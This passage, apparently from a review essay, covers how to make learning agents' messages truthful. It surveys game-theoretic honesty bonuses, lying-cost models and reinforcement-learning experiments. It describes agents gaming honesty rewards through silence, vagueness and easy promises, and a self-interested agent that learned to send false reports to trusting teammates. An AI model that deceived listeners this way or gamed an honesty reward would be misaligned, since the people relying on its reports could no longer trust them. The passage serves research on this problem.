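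A bonus above 1 also answers Aumann's objection, because it makes the message "stag", which was already self-committing, self-signalling too. On hearing "stag", the listener can reason that a speaker who planned to hunt rabbits would have done better to say so. A truthful "rabbits" guarantees her 7 + κ, which is more than 8, the most she could get from a false "stag". So she must be planning to hunt stag, and his best response is to join her. If she expects him to reason this way, she announces "stag", hunts it and gets 9 + κ.

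This argument holds only if the listener knows about the bonus and assumes that the speaker understands her own interests. An agent that learns only from its own rewards may do neither, although it could learn the same behaviour from experience. A smaller bonus might also be enough. Charness cites a model by Hurkens in which sending a message reduces the sender's payoff by an arbitrarily small amount, and suggests that it predicts a successful stag hunt if senders even slightly dislike sending false signals.

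The bonus also makes a speaker who has announced "stag" more likely to follow through. Without it, she should hunt stag only if she thinks there is at least a 7/8 probability that the listener will too. A bonus of 1 lowers this threshold to 3/4, and a bonus of 3 lowers it to 1/2.

### The general condition

Let u(*a*, *m*) be the speaker's ordinary reward if she announces act *m* and then does act *a*, taking into account how the listener responds to *m*. If she can choose both the announcement and the act, telling the truth is her best choice when

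κ > [ highest u(*a*, *m*) with *a* different from *m* ] − [ highest u(*a*, *a*) ]

The right-hand side is her gain from lying. With the trusting listener, this gain is 5 − 3 = 2 in the prisoner's dilemma and 8 − 9 = −1 in Aumann's game. If her act is already fixed, she chooses only what to announce, and the gain is 5 − 1 = 4 for a committed defector and 8 − 7 = 1 for a committed rabbit hunter.

If the listener ignores the speaker's messages, any positive bonus κ is enough to make her truthful. The more he trusts her, the larger κ must be, so a bonus that is large enough at first can become too small as he learns to trust her. Suppose a listener in the prisoner's dilemma always defects on hearing "defect" but cooperates with some probability on hearing "cooperate". If that probability is 0.1, any κ above 0.4 makes the speaker truthful, and she announces that she will defect. If the probability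 is 0.5, κ must exceed 1.5, and if it is 1, κ must exceed 2.

The condition also assumes that the designer checks every announcement. If the designer checks a random half of the rounds and gives the bonus only in those, κ must be twice as large.

A fixed bonus works less well when the gain from lying varies. Suppose the bonus κ is 2, and the speaker would gain 1 by lying in 19 out of 20 rounds but 10 in the other round. She tells the truth 95% of the time, which looks good in a training log. But she lies when she gains the most from it, and the listener may also have the most to lose in those rounds.

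### When lying costs are too small

In the two games above, a bonus below the threshold doesn't change what the speaker does. Economists have also modeled lies that can be large or small, and in those models a cost too small to prevent lying still affects what people say. These models mostly concern private facts, which the speaker cannot change to make her report true.

In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik (2009) added a penalty that grows with the size of the lie to Crawford and Sobel's model. The sender knows a number between 0 and 1 and wants the receiver to think it is higher. Almost every sender exaggerates in the equilibria that Kartik studies. Senders with different low numbers make different claims, so the receiver can work out each number exactly. Senders with high numbers all claim the maximum because they can't claim anything higher. Reports are close to the truth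 when the penalty is very large, but they are extremely exaggerated and carry little information when it is very small.

Kartik gives formulas for a simple case in which every number is equally likely and the sender wants the receiver to overshoot by 0.25. She loses the square of the distance between the receiver's choice and her ideal, plus *k* times the square of her exaggeration. With no penalty for lying (*k* = 0), she could convey nothing. With *k* = 0.25, a sender whose number is 0.1 claims about 0.48, and the receiver correctly infers 0.1. All senders with numbers above about 0.28 claim 1, the maximum. If *k* rises to 1, the sender with 0.1 claims about 0.26, and only those above about 0.66 claim 1.

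A sender with 0.1 gains nothing by exaggerating, because the receiver corrects for it. She exaggerates anyway because the receiver expects it and would take an honest 0.1 to mean almost zero. Her message is informative but untruthful, and it would mislead a newcomer who took it literally.

Such exaggeration could occur with announcements of future acts if the designer reduced the bonus gradually as the mismatch grew. Suppose an agent announces how much it will contribute to a joint project. It gains 1 from a trusting partner for every extra unit it announces, and the designer deducts *k* times the square of the difference between its announcement and its contribution. The agent then overstates its contribution by 1/(2*k*), which is half a unit if *k* is 1 and a tenth of a unit if *k* is 5. A higher *k* reduces the exaggeration but never removes it, because the deduction for a small enough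 overstatement is always less than the gain. A flat bonus κ avoids this, because even the smallest mismatch forfeits all of it, but it gives the agent no reason to prefer a small lie to a large one.

Exaggeration is less widespread when the listener has only two options. Sanesi and Vaccari (2026), in *A Case for Competition in Information Provision*, study a sender who wants a receiver to approve something more often than a fully informed receiver would. They define the sender's reach as the largest exaggeration whose benefit to the sender outweighs its downside. Lying helps the sender only when it could affect the decision, so the sender misreports when the facts fall in a range around the receiver's cutoff for approval and tells the truth otherwise.

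Suppose a manager knows the value of a project, which is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1. The owner approves the project if its expected value is at least zero. The manager gains the project's value plus 1 if it is approved, and loses *k* times the square of any exaggeration. If *k* is 0.5, then in the least informative equilibrium she reports every value between −0.5 and 0.5 as 0.5. These projects are worth zero on average, which is just enough for the owner to approve them. At −0.5, she gains 0.5 from approval and loses 0.5 from lying, so she would not lie about anything worse. Raising *k* to 3 halves the range, to between −0.25 and 0.25. The manager lies even about projects slightly above zero, because the owner would reject a report of 0.1 as an exaggeration. A more sceptical owner could do better, and in Sanesi and Vaccari's most informative equilibrium he decides as well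 as he would if he knew the project's value.

In the equilibria that Sanesi and Vaccari compare, a second speaker with the opposite bias helps the listener if her lying costs are high enough. But Vaccari (2021), in *Competition in Signaling*, finds that some misreporting occurs in every equilibrium with two oppositely biased speakers, even though babbling is no longer an equilibrium. In the equilibria that Vaccari considers plausible, both speakers are certain to tell the truth only when the facts are extreme.

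*Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* concerns messages about future acts, but in its main model, sending a reassurance lowers the sender's payoff whether or not the reassurance is true. Two groups play a stag hunt, and some groups are hostile and always choose conflict. If the reduction in payoff is too small, hostile groups also send reassurances, which then stop being persuasive. If it is too large, nobody sends them. In between, peaceful groups send them only some of the time, after a past encounter that alarmed them, and the messages barely persuade the listener. A match bonus is better targeted because it depends on whether the announcement is true.

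### Ways around the bonus

A speaker who faces a bonus large enough to deter outright lies can still look for messages that the bonus doesn't cover, the simplest being silence. Suppose the listener in the prisoner's dilemma cooperates unless he hears "defect". The speaker can then earn 5 by saying nothing and defecting, but only 3, before any bonus, by promising to cooperate and doing so. A bonus above 2 still makes the kept promise more attractive. A fine for false announcements wouldn't deter her, however large, because it doesn't apply to silence.

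The receiver can remove this temptation by assuming the worst when the sender stays silent. Kartik extends his model to let the sender withhold information at no cost. In the equilibria he constructs, the receiver takes silence to mean the lowest possible number, so the sender gains nothing by withholding.

This works because everyone knows which way the sender wants to mislead. In another of Farrell and Rabin's examples, Sally knows which of two tasks an employer needs done. If she tells him, he hires her for that task and she earns 2. If she stays silent, he hires her as a manager who can choose the task, and she earns 3. She prefers silence whichever task is the right one, so the employer learns nothing from it. A bonus above 1 for a true statement would persuade her to speak, but a fine for a false one would not.

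Vagueness is harder to deal with because a vague message can still earn the bonus. If a speaker announces "I will cooperate or defect" and the codebook counts either act as a match, she always earns κ. If the listener then cooperates, she earns 5 + κ by defecting, which is more than the 3 + κ from keeping a promise to cooperate, however large κ is. Kartik also considers vague claims, such as a statement that the number lies within some range. The sender incurs no penalty if the range contains the true number, but the receiver assumes the lowest number in the range, which again removes the advantage. A designer who cannot rely on such a sceptical listener could withhold or reduce the bonus for announcements that leave the act open.

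A speaker can also make precise promises that are easy to keep. If the sign on the driver's roof could show "staying in my lane", she could show it at every junction, stay in her lane and collect κ without revealing whether she will stop. A bonus that is the same for every kept promise encourages her to promise things she would have done anyway. She gains least from lying about these things, and promises about them are often the least useful to a listener. To prevent this, the designer must decide which acts she has to announce.

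Finally, a speaker may match her act to her message to collect the bonus even when the act has become a bad idea, so the bonus needs an upper limit as well as a lower one. Suppose a hunter in Aumann's game announces "stag" and then learns that her partner has gone after rabbits. She gets 7 by switching to rabbits and only the bonus, κ, by hunting stag alone, so she switches if κ is below 7. Any bonus between 1 and 7 therefore makes a committed rabbit hunter tell the truth and still lets a stag hunter change her plans.

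No such range exists in the prisoner's dilemma. A speaker who has promised to cooperate and then learns that the listener will defect gets 1 by defecting and κ by cooperating, so she breaks her promise only if κ is below 1. But κ must exceed 2 to make her keep her promise to a listener who cooperates. A bonus that large also makes her keep her promise to a listener who defects, so a listener who knows this can defect and get 5, while she gets only the bonus.

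## Training experiments that measure or reward the speaker's consistency

The thresholds for the match bonus assume that a speaker finds her best option. Agents that learn by trial and error may miss it, and may also pick up habits that bring no reward. In two 2019 studies of such agents with a message channel, Lowe and colleagues measured speaker consistency without rewarding it, and Eccles and colleagues trained speakers to make their messages depend on what they had experienced.

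### Consistent messages that nobody used

In the first study, by Lowe and colleagues, two agents who could both see the payoff table exchanged symbols and then acted simultaneously. The researchers first kept each table fixed throughout training, and the agents didn't learn to communicate with any of the tables tested. Where interests partly agreed, each agent settled on a single action, so speaker consistency was zero. This happened even in Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two players want to go out together but prefer different events. An announcement could have helped there, but the agents could adapt to each other's habits without one.

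The researchers then drew new payoffs at random for every round, which made the other agent's next action harder to predict. Each agent had 2, 4 or 8 actions and 4, 6 or 10 symbols for its messages. In the two-action games, speaker consistency rose to 0.202, compared with about 0.001 for randomly chosen messages. The figures appear to use natural logarithms, which would make 0.202 about 0.29 bits. The driver at the junction would get a similar score if she stopped on half her trips and her sign matched her action on 80% of all her trips.

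Lowe and colleagues tested whether the agents were announcing their moves in order to coordinate. They trained new agents and replaced every message with a random symbol before the other agent saw it, so nothing an agent sent could affect its partner or its own reward. Speaker consistency was still 0.198, and the average reward was 1.42, compared with 1.43 with the real messages.

The table shows speaker consistency in these two set-ups and in two others.

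| How the agents trained | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| With random symbols delivered in place of the messages | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| With the message output left untrained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| With separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

The correlation came from the design of the network. Each agent processed the payoffs in shared layers, which fed one output layer for actions and another for messages. Because the action output layer is linear, it can pick the right action only if the shared layers already separate the situations that call for different actions, and training makes them do so. The message output layer draws on the same shared layers, so it tends to produce different symbols before different actions, even if its own weights are random and never change.

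With separate networks for messages and actions, the correlation almost vanished in the two-action and eight-action games, though some remained with four actions. The pattern also held when the agents played repeatedly, remembered the last five rounds and learned with a different algorithm. In this setting, speaker consistency in the two-action games was 0.169 normally, 0.195 with scrambled messages and 0.016 with separate networks.

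A mutual-information bonus would have rewarded these agents for a correlation between their messages and actions that already arose by accident. They would have received the bonus even if the messages had been scrambled. The symbols were neither truthful nor untruthful, because the agents had no shared meaning for them. Lowe and colleagues suspect that the same correlation could arise wherever messages and actions share network layers, which is common in reinforcement learning, but they do not claim that it often does.

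### Changing the message to see whether it matters

Scrambling shows that the correlation didn't depend on the messages being received. To find out whether the normally trained agents used the messages at all, Lowe and colleagues calculated what they call the causal influence of communication. In each of 1,000 games, they replaced the message with every possible symbol in turn, held everything else fixed, and recorded the listener's action probabilities. From these they calculated how strongly the listener's action depended on the message, then averaged the result over all the games.

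Doing this separately for each game is important, as one of their examples shows. Suppose a speaker always announces its action truthfully and the listener always makes the best reply. With random payoffs, the best reply to "I will take action 1" is action 1 in some games and action 2 in others. An earlier measure, instantaneous coordination, counts how often each message and each reply occur together over many games. By that count the two look unrelated, so the measure would give a score of zero, although the listener relies on every message.

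As calculated in the paper, the minimum score with four symbols is 1.386 rather than zero, and a message with no effect receives that score. The average in the two-action games was 1.408. The share of games within 2% of the minimum was 89.3% with two actions and 99.9% with eight. The agents hardly used the messages, which were redundant given the payoff table.

Lowe and colleagues recommend testing for communication by training one set of agents with the channel and another without it, then comparing their rewards. They advise against switching off the channel after training to see whether the reward falls, because a neural network can fail on unfamiliar input even if the messages it used to receive meant nothing. A higher reward with the channel is strong evidence of communication, but an equal reward doesn't rule it out, since agents without it may reach the same result by convention. Garrido-Merchán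 (2026) treats the causal effect of messages on actions as the counterpart of positive listening.

### A loss that ties messages to the speaker's history

Eccles and colleagues turned positive signalling from a measurement into a training target to help agents escape the babbling equilibrium. If the listener has a single best action without communication, it should keep taking that action as long as the messages are close to random, even if they contain a slight pattern. Training algorithms also commonly reward some randomness to encourage exploration, which keeps the speaker's messages close to random.

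Their remedy for the speaker starts from the mutual information between its message and its history, which is everything the speaker has observed, done and heard so far. This equals the entropy of the messages overall minus the entropy of the message given the history. It is high when the speaker uses all its symbols about equally often across situations but chooses predictably among them in any one situation.

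Training directly on this quantity gave poor results, and Eccles and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, the mutual information is highest when the speaker always sends the same symbol in a given situation, and at that point the slope of the entropy term, which determines how strongly training adjusts the network, becomes infinite. Second, such a speaker's code is hard to change. To move gradually from one symbol to another, the speaker must pass through a point where the two are equally likely, and there the entropy is at least 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. The training goal penalises that uncertainty, which hinders the switch to a better code.

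They therefore stopped asking for complete predictability and set a target for the entropy given the history. Training minimises the following loss, averaged over the speaker's histories:

signalling loss = [ H(message given history) − target ]² − λ × H(message overall)

H is entropy and λ is a weight. (The paper's pseudocode puts the weight on the squared term instead.) The second term favours varied messages overall, and the first keeps the speaker's unpredictability in each situation at a chosen target, usually about half the maximum. In a game with five symbols the maximum is 1.61 and the target was 0.8, equivalent to an even choice between about 2.2 symbols. In a game with 20 symbols the target was 1.0. Both targets are above 0.69, the entropy of an even choice between two symbols, so a speaker can switch symbols without moving away from the target. The exact target made little difference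 to the results.

The target also limits how much the messages can convey. If a speaker with five symbols met both goals exactly, the mutual information would be 0.81, half the channel's maximum. The ordinary reward can still push the speaker towards more predictable messages if these help the listener.

This loss is not strictly a correlation reward, because the history doesn't include the speaker's next action. The driver could satisfy it with a sign that showed whether she had come from the north or the south, which may reveal nothing about whether she is about to stop. If her action depends on her history but not on the sign, her speaker consistency cannot exceed the mutual information between sign and history. Raising that mutual information raises the limit on her speaker consistency, but does not by itself make her signs more consistent with her actions.

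Eccles and colleagues also designed a loss for the listener. The listener's network runs once with the real messages and once with zeros in their place. Training fits the second output to the listener's average behaviour when the messages are unknown, and rewards the listener for the difference between the two outputs. The loss takes all earlier messages into account. A version that used only the latest message brought no improvement over training without any help on the speaker's side.

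### What the signalling loss achieved

In the simpler of Eccles and colleagues' two tasks, the speaker saw a picture of a handwritten digit and sent one of 20 symbols. The listener saw a second digit and had to name the sum of the two. Both earned 1 for a correct answer and nothing otherwise. Without communication, the listener can only guess the speaker's digit, so it is right about one time in ten. A run counted as successful if its final average reward was above 0.2.

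The other task, Treasure Hunt, takes place in a grid with four vertical tunnels, one of which has treasure at the bottom. One agent, the finder, moves along a passage below the tunnels and can see the treasure when nearby but never reach it. The other, the collector, can enter the tunnels from above but, without messages, would have to search them one by one. Each agent sees only a small square around itself and sends one of five symbols at every step. Both earn a reward of 1 each time the collector reaches the treasure, which then reappears in a random tunnel. A run counted as successful if its final reward was above 13, the highest reached in 50 runs without a communication channel.

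| Extra training loss | Digit summing: successful runs | Treasure Hunt: successful runs | Treasure Hunt: average final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% | 12.45 |
| Signalling | 98% | 84% | 14.22 |
| Listening | 88% | 64% | 13.94 |
| Both | 100% | 94% | 15.14 |

Each percentage comes from 50 runs. The 95% confidence intervals for Treasure Hunt are 18% to 42% without any extra loss and 71% to 92% with the signalling loss, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The 0% in digit summing is also unlikely to be due to poor settings, because Eccles and colleagues searched a range of exploration bonuses and found none that worked. For comparison, they also tried a reward for influencing the listener, which brought no significant improvement in either task.

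They also checked why the signalling loss worked. During training on digit summing, they repeatedly calculated how much reward a perfect listener could gain from the speaker's current messages, and how much a perfect speaker could gain from the current listener. With the signalling loss, the listener's possible gain rose first and the speaker's followed. The listening loss reversed this order. Each loss gave the agent it was not applied to something to learn from.

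The signalling loss made success in Treasure Hunt three times as frequent, but the successful codes were no more useful. Among successful runs, the average reward was 14.67 without any extra loss and 14.69 with the signalling loss. Using both losses raised this average to 15.41, although the agents still often stopped at a code that was only partly useful. In the median run with both losses, the finder went to the rightmost tunnel and reported only on that one. When it sent one symbol, the treasure was in that tunnel about 75% of the time. When it sent another, the treasure was in each of the four tunnels between 20% and 28% of the time, so this symbol gave almost no information about where to look.

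This follows from the formula, because a symbol that depends on the finder's own position satisfies the loss as well as one that depends on the treasure's position. Only the ordinary reward favours symbols that depend on the treasure's position, and once the agents can collect some treasure using a code, small changes to it may not help them collect more.

Eccles and colleagues then tested whether the collector was following the messages. After 100 steps, they overrode the channel with a constant symbol, the one most strongly associated with a particular tunnel. In the median run, the collector reached that tunnel after 36 steps on average, compared with 101 when the finder's own messages went through. In the best run, the figures were 41 and 85. The collector clearly listened, unlike the agents in the matrix games. But it followed the symbol even when the symbol had no connection with the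 treasure, so a finder could probably have misled it.

Neither task gave the speaker a reason to mislead the listener, because both agents receive the same reward. In digit summing, a speaker that misleads the listener loses its own point too. Once the listener understands the code, the speaker's gain from lying is negative, so any positive match bonus would exceed it. These experiments therefore can't show whether the signalling loss would make a speaker truthful if lying increased its reward, or how large a bonus that would take. An inverted code would also have satisfied the loss as well as any other code.

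Eccles and colleagues note that when agents' interests conflict, signalling and listening can each harm an agent by making it easier to exploit. The survey *Emergent Language* suggests that agents may need partly competitive settings to learn to lie and to detect lies.

### Further tests of the signalling loss

Two later studies support the claim that such a loss helps agents start using a channel. In *Emergent Communication with World Models* (2020), the baseline agents found no useful code without a signalling loss, even in a simple classification game.

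*Inductive Bias for Emergent Communication in a Continuous Setting* (2023) extended the idea to messages made of continuous numbers instead of separate symbols. It compared training on the ordinary reward, on a signalling loss, and on both, with 30 runs of each combination in two games. Adding the signalling loss usually improved learning. But in the Negotiation game, learning was unstable, and the agents' message code seemed to switch between helping them and not helping them. Agents could earn about 0.92 in that game without messages, so communication had less to add than in the other game, where the best possible average without it was 0.11.

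Li, Zhou and colleagues (2021) measured positive signalling without rewarding it. In *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, they trained four predators to catch prey together on a small grid where they could see prey but not one another. They then used a separate classifier to predict each predator's action from the message it had sent. The classifier was most accurate for continuous messages and least accurate when each message was a single symbol from a fixed list.

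These accuracies are hard to interpret because the predators' design has the feature that misled observers of the matrix games: one shared part of the network processed what a predator saw for both its message and its action. The scores used to pick its message also fed directly into its choice of action. A predator's messages would therefore probably correlate with its actions to some degree even if the other predators ignored them.

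Li and colleagues measured listening in a similar way, by predicting a predator's action from the messages it had received. This is also weak evidence, since two predators may be responding to the same prey. Their other experiment is more convincing because it changed the messages. A person chose one predator's messages using a chart of what usually accompanied each message. The predators did slightly worse than with that predator's own messages but better than with random ones.

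It is easier to show that an agent is listening when it has no other source of information. In *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, one of three hunting agents is blind by design. In a sample run, another agent finds the prey and broadcasts a message, and the blind agent immediately turns round and heads towards the prey. The blind agent has nothing like the payoff table that made messages redundant in the matrix games.

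### Rewarding information in 2025 and 2026

The newer methods differ from the signalling loss in what they reward and in how much they rely on help from outside the speaker. Zhu and colleagues reward messages from which a network can predict the sender's action. This is closer to speaker consistency than rewarding a link between messages and the sender's history, as the signalling loss does. They tested the method in StarCraft battles, in simulated football, and in a grid game where one agent can collect a diamond only while another stands on a button of the same colour.

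When Zhu and colleagues removed the prediction network, the system learned more slowly or won a smaller share of games. In some games both a small and a large weight on the prediction term worked, but in others the weight needed careful tuning together with the threshold for discarding unimportant messages. A poor combination sharply lowered the win rate. They recommend starting with a small weight and raising it gradually, and they attribute some of the failures to constraining the messages too heavily. Messages that forecast the sender's action leave less room for other things its teammates may need to know.

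The newer system's agents also learned under easier conditions than those of Eccles and colleagues, who trained each agent separately, so a speaker could learn what helped the listener only through the shared reward. In the newer system, training adjusts the sender's messages directly, based on how they affect the receivers' networks. The prediction term therefore improved messages that the receivers were already shaping, and the comparison doesn't show that it could start communication between agents trained separately.

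Chen and colleagues reward language-model agents for true statements that help teammates find the best option, which links messages to facts rather than to the speaker's actions. For comparison, they trained the same models in the same environment with a reward for only the team's final result. They tested all the models on seven other collaborative tasks, each scored from 0 to 100. The largest model's scores totaled 352.6 before training, 363.7 after training with the result-only reward, and 384.4 after training with the reward for helpful true statements. Across the three models, the advantage over the result-only reward was 20.7 to 24.9 points, or about three points per task.

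That advantage can't be credited to the reward for statements alone, because the full method also rewards agents for asking useful questions and for using what they have heard in their own answers. Agents did seem to listen better. In the same check for common failures that found almost no change in withheld information, they ignored their teammates' input in 22.8% of conversations, down from 26.3%.

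Unlike a flat match bonus, this reward also penalizes a lie more when it does more harm. Suppose a true rating raises the probability that each of two listeners should assign to the right option from one quarter to one half. The total gain is two bits, which the program multiplies by 0.7 because listeners miss some messages. After deducting 0.01 for making a statement, the program gives the speaker 1.39. If the speaker invents a rating with the same effect, it gets no credit and loses 0.05. If the invented rating instead lowers both listeners' probabilities from one half to one quarter, the speaker loses 1.45.

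But the penalties for a single message can't add up to more than 2, so an agent that stood to gain more than that by misleading its teammates would still benefit overall. Chen and colleagues did not need to set a limit that would deter such an agent, because the agents in their training task were all looking for the same option.

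## Whether a listener who can stop listening keeps the speaker honest

A designer may not need to reward honesty directly if listeners can punish a liar by ignoring it. Jaques and colleagues used this idea to design a reward for speakers that change what their listeners do. They argue that such a speaker has to send useful information, because a listener that learns only from its own reward will disregard messages that don't help it. They tested the reward in mixed-motive games, where speakers might also gain by misleading others.

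### Rewarding a speaker for its influence

The influence reward compares what the listener is likely to do after a message with what it would do on average across the messages the speaker might have sent. For one listener, the reward for a message *m* is

influence = Σ p(r | m) × log₂ [ p(r | m) / p(r) ]

Here p(r | m) is the probability that the listener responds to message *m* with action *r*, and p(r) is the average of p(r | m) over all possible messages, weighted by how likely the speaker was to send each one. Both probabilities are conditional on the listener's own observations. The sum is over all the listener's actions, and a speaker with several listeners receives the total across them.

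Suppose the driver at the junction shows "stop" and "go" equally often. The other driver waits on 90% of trips after seeing "go" and on 10% after seeing "stop", so he waits half the time on average. She then gets a reward of 0.53 bits for either sign, and would get nothing if he ignored her signs. The formula doesn't include her own next move, so this is not a correlation reward, and she gets as much for a false sign that he believes as for a true one.

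The formula can even reward false signs for a time. Suppose she stops on only one trip in ten and always shows the right sign, and he responds as before. He now waits on 82% of trips, so "go" hardly changes his behaviour and earns 0.04 bits, while "stop" earns 1.79 bits. If she learned only from the influence reward, she would start showing "stop" before driving on. The other driver limits this, because he will trust the sign less as it becomes less reliable.

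The argument of Jaques and colleagues therefore depends on the listener being able to ignore a message. They concede that an agent could also gain influence in harmful ways through its actions, for example by standing in another agent's path, which the other agent cannot ignore.

### Results in Cleanup and Harvest

In both games, five agents each get a reward of 1 for every apple they collect. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and an agent cannot pick apples while cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when few are left nearby, so agents that pick too quickly destroy the supply. An agent gains in the short run by leaving the cleaning or the restraint to others, but every agent earns more if they all cooperate.

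At every step, each agent sent a symbol that the others received one step later. The agents learned their actions from the ordinary reward alone and their messages from a weighted sum of the ordinary reward and the influence reward. They learned faster than agents that had the same channel but no influence reward, and as a group they earned significantly more for most of training in both games. Their final total was 166 in Cleanup and 951 in Harvest, compared with 89 and 485 for standard agents. The standard agents had no channel, so some of that difference may come from the channel itself.

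These results come from the best training settings found in a search, with five random seeds each. Jaques and colleagues also left out Harvest runs in which one agent never learned to collect apples, because having one fewer competitor raises the group's total. The advantage remained when they compared the five best settings for each method.

Speakers with the influence reward also had higher speaker consistency than the comparison agents, although nothing rewarded them for it directly. Listeners responded to them selectively. A speaker's influence was above its average in fewer than 10% of steps, and in those steps its symbols were closely related to a listener's next action. Jaques and colleagues conclude that speakers learned to announce their own actions and gained influence when an announcement mattered to another agent.

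The agents most influenced by messages also tended to earn more reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest across 100 combinations of training settings and random seeds. This fits the argument, but good training settings could make agents both more attentive to messages and better at collecting apples, without one causing the other. The correlation also can't show that the messages were truthful, because a listener can benefit from a message that means the opposite of what it says once it has learned to reverse it.

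The Cleanup experiment also removed much of the incentive to lie. In its best setting, the ordinary reward had zero weight in training the messages, so a speaker that got more apples by misleading a neighbour would not have learned from those apples to repeat the message. In Harvest, the best setting kept the ordinary reward at its full weight, so speakers could still learn to lie for apples.

Jaques and colleagues studied agents that met repeatedly, so a speaker that lied would lose influence over time. They also acknowledge that this may not hold when agents meet only once.

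### When the speaker has no influence to begin with

The influence reward also requires a listener that already responds to messages. When Eccles and colleagues gave it to the speaker in their digit-summing task, none of 50 runs succeeded, while 98% of runs succeeded with their signalling loss.

They suggest that the reward gave the speaker no reason to link its symbols to its digit. If the listener's habits are fixed, the speaker's influence depends on how often it sends each symbol, not on when. The driver could also earn her 0.53 bits by choosing her sign with a coin toss, as long as the other driver kept responding to it. But a listener can't learn anything from random symbols, and in the digit task the speaker apparently never gained any influence.

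It is not clear why the same reward helped in Cleanup and Harvest. The reason may be that the agents there produced messages and actions from shared network layers. Lowe and colleagues found that this design can accidentally correlate messages with actions, which would give listeners something to respond to from the start. This could not happen in the digit task, where the speaker's only action is sending its symbol. However, the agents in Treasure Hunt, the other task Eccles and colleagues used, also had shared layers, and the influence reward brought no significant improvement there either.

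Because both tasks were cooperative, these failures don't show whether the reward keeps a speaker honest once listeners pay attention.

### Listeners that keep trusting a liar

Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens when listeners use the messages they receive but cannot adapt. They trained a team of cooperative agents that exchanged messages about what they saw. Then they replaced one member with a self-interested agent and trained it only on its own reward, while the other agents' networks stayed fixed. Finally, they let the cooperative agents resume learning.

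The three tasks take place on a grid. In the first, six agents explore an area, and an agent earns a reward for entering a square that none of them has visited yet. The second is similar, but only squares in one half of the area bring a reward. In the third, 16 agents travel to assigned destinations and cannot share a square, and each earns a reward for every step it spends at its destination.

The table shows the average reward per agent. In the first column of results, the self-interested agent could not send messages.

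| Task and agents | No messages from the self-interested agent | Messages to fixed listeners | Messages after listeners adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole area: self-interested agent | 45.5 | 103.7 | 32.9 |
| Whole area: cooperative agents | 58.6 | 45.6 | 60.8 |
| Half the area: self-interested agent | 27.6 | 90.9 | 10.4 |
| Half the area: cooperative agents | 47.5 | 34.8 | 50.8 |
| Travel: self-interested agent | 17.8 | 37.7 | 5.6 |
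| Travel: cooperative agents | 28.0 | 8.9 | 27.1 |

The self-interested agent got more than twice as much reward in every task when it could send messages to fixed listeners. To find out what it was sending, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a separate network to take a cooperative agent's message and reconstruct what that agent had seen. The reconstructions were accurate for the cooperative agents but not for the self-interested one. In the exploration tasks, the self-interested agent sent false reports of which squares it had visited, and its listeners formed a false picture of how much of the area the team had covered.

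We can call these messages untruthful because the team had developed a shared code before the self-interested agent arrived. The agent gave no weight to the others' rewards, and deceiving them increased its own because they were competing for the same squares. It had not been instructed to deceive. In a further test, a barrier separated it from the others so that they no longer competed, and its messages made no difference to anyone's reward.

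Once the listeners adapted, the self-interested agent lost its advantage and even earned less than it had without messages, although this may be partly because the others had also adapted to how it moved. The listeners had apparently learned to discount that agent's messages while still using one another's. On the task with half the area, they earned 50.8 each, close to the 52.9 of the original team and well above the 38.9 of a team trained without messages.

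This supports half of Jaques and colleagues' argument, since listeners that can learn do protect themselves. It doesn't show that the speaker then becomes honest. The self-interested agent seems to have stopped learning while the others adapted, and Blumenkamp and Prorok leave training both sides together to future work. Their method also gave the liar an unusual advantage, because the liar's training used the listeners' networks to calculate how each message would change their actions. An agent learning by trial and error would have to discover this from experience.

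### Lies that a listener tolerates

Even a listener that has fully adapted may still follow a speaker that often lies, as long as the messages are worth following on average. Lin, Li and colleagues (2023) trained agents on a standard economic example of this in *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. A professor writes letters for students, one third of them strong and two thirds weak. A company's hiring manager earns 1 for hiring a strong student, loses 1 for hiring a weak one, and cannot tell them apart without the letters. The professor earns 1 for every student the manager hires.

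In an example with 30 students, 10 are strong. The manager would lose 10 by hiring all 30, so without useful letters he hires nobody. If the professor recommends only the strong students, both earn 10. But she earns more by also recommending 10 of the weak students. The manager then hires 20 people, half of them strong, and earns zero. He has no reason to ignore the letters, because he would also earn zero if he did.

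| The professor's letters | Students hired | Professor earns | Manager earns | Training that led to this outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry no information | None | 0 | 0 | Each agent's own reward |
| Recommend only strong students | 10 | 10 | 10 | Corrections from the manager's network |
| Recommend all strong students and half the weak ones | 20 | 20 | 0 | Own reward plus an obedience constraint |

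All three outcomes appeared in the experiments. When the professor's network learned only from its own reward, the two agents ended up babbling. Here, the manager's freedom to ignore the letters did not make them honest, and communication broke down. Lin and colleagues explain that a sender's early messages are mostly random, which quickly destroys the receiver's trust, and that neither side can then restore communication alone.

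Honest letters emerged under DIAL, an earlier method that passes corrections from the receiver's network back to the sender's. DIAL produces honesty by training the sender to help the receiver, which removes the conflict of interest.

Lin and colleagues' own method trains the sender under an obedience constraint. The receiver must do at least as well by responding to a message as usual as it would by responding as if it had received a different one. Under this constraint, the professor learned the third habit, in which half of the recommended students are weak. The constraint captures the condition Jaques and colleagues rely on, that a listener follows only messages that don't leave it worse off. A speaker can meet that condition exactly and still keep the whole benefit of communication for itself.

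A listener who thinks ahead can demand more honesty. Lin and colleagues point out that the manager might refuse to hire anyone, even when the letters are just good enough to follow, to try to force the professor to be more honest later. In this example, the manager earns zero whether he refuses or follows the letters. But refusing works only if the professor learns from the refusals and both expect to keep dealing with each other.

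In Lin and colleagues' second task, the sender's and receiver's goals conflict more sharply. The receiver walks around a grid looking for a green apple but can see only its own position. The sender sees the whole grid and earns a reward only when the receiver reaches a red apple. Lin and colleagues judge their method mainly by how much the sender earns, so good results on this task are evidence of effective persuasion, not honesty.

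### Learning to talk when interests conflict

The letters show how much a speaker could get away with. Two studies have used Crawford and Sobel's game to examine a separate question, which is how much information survives when both sides keep adjusting. In this game, the bias is how far the sender wants the receiver to overshoot the true number.

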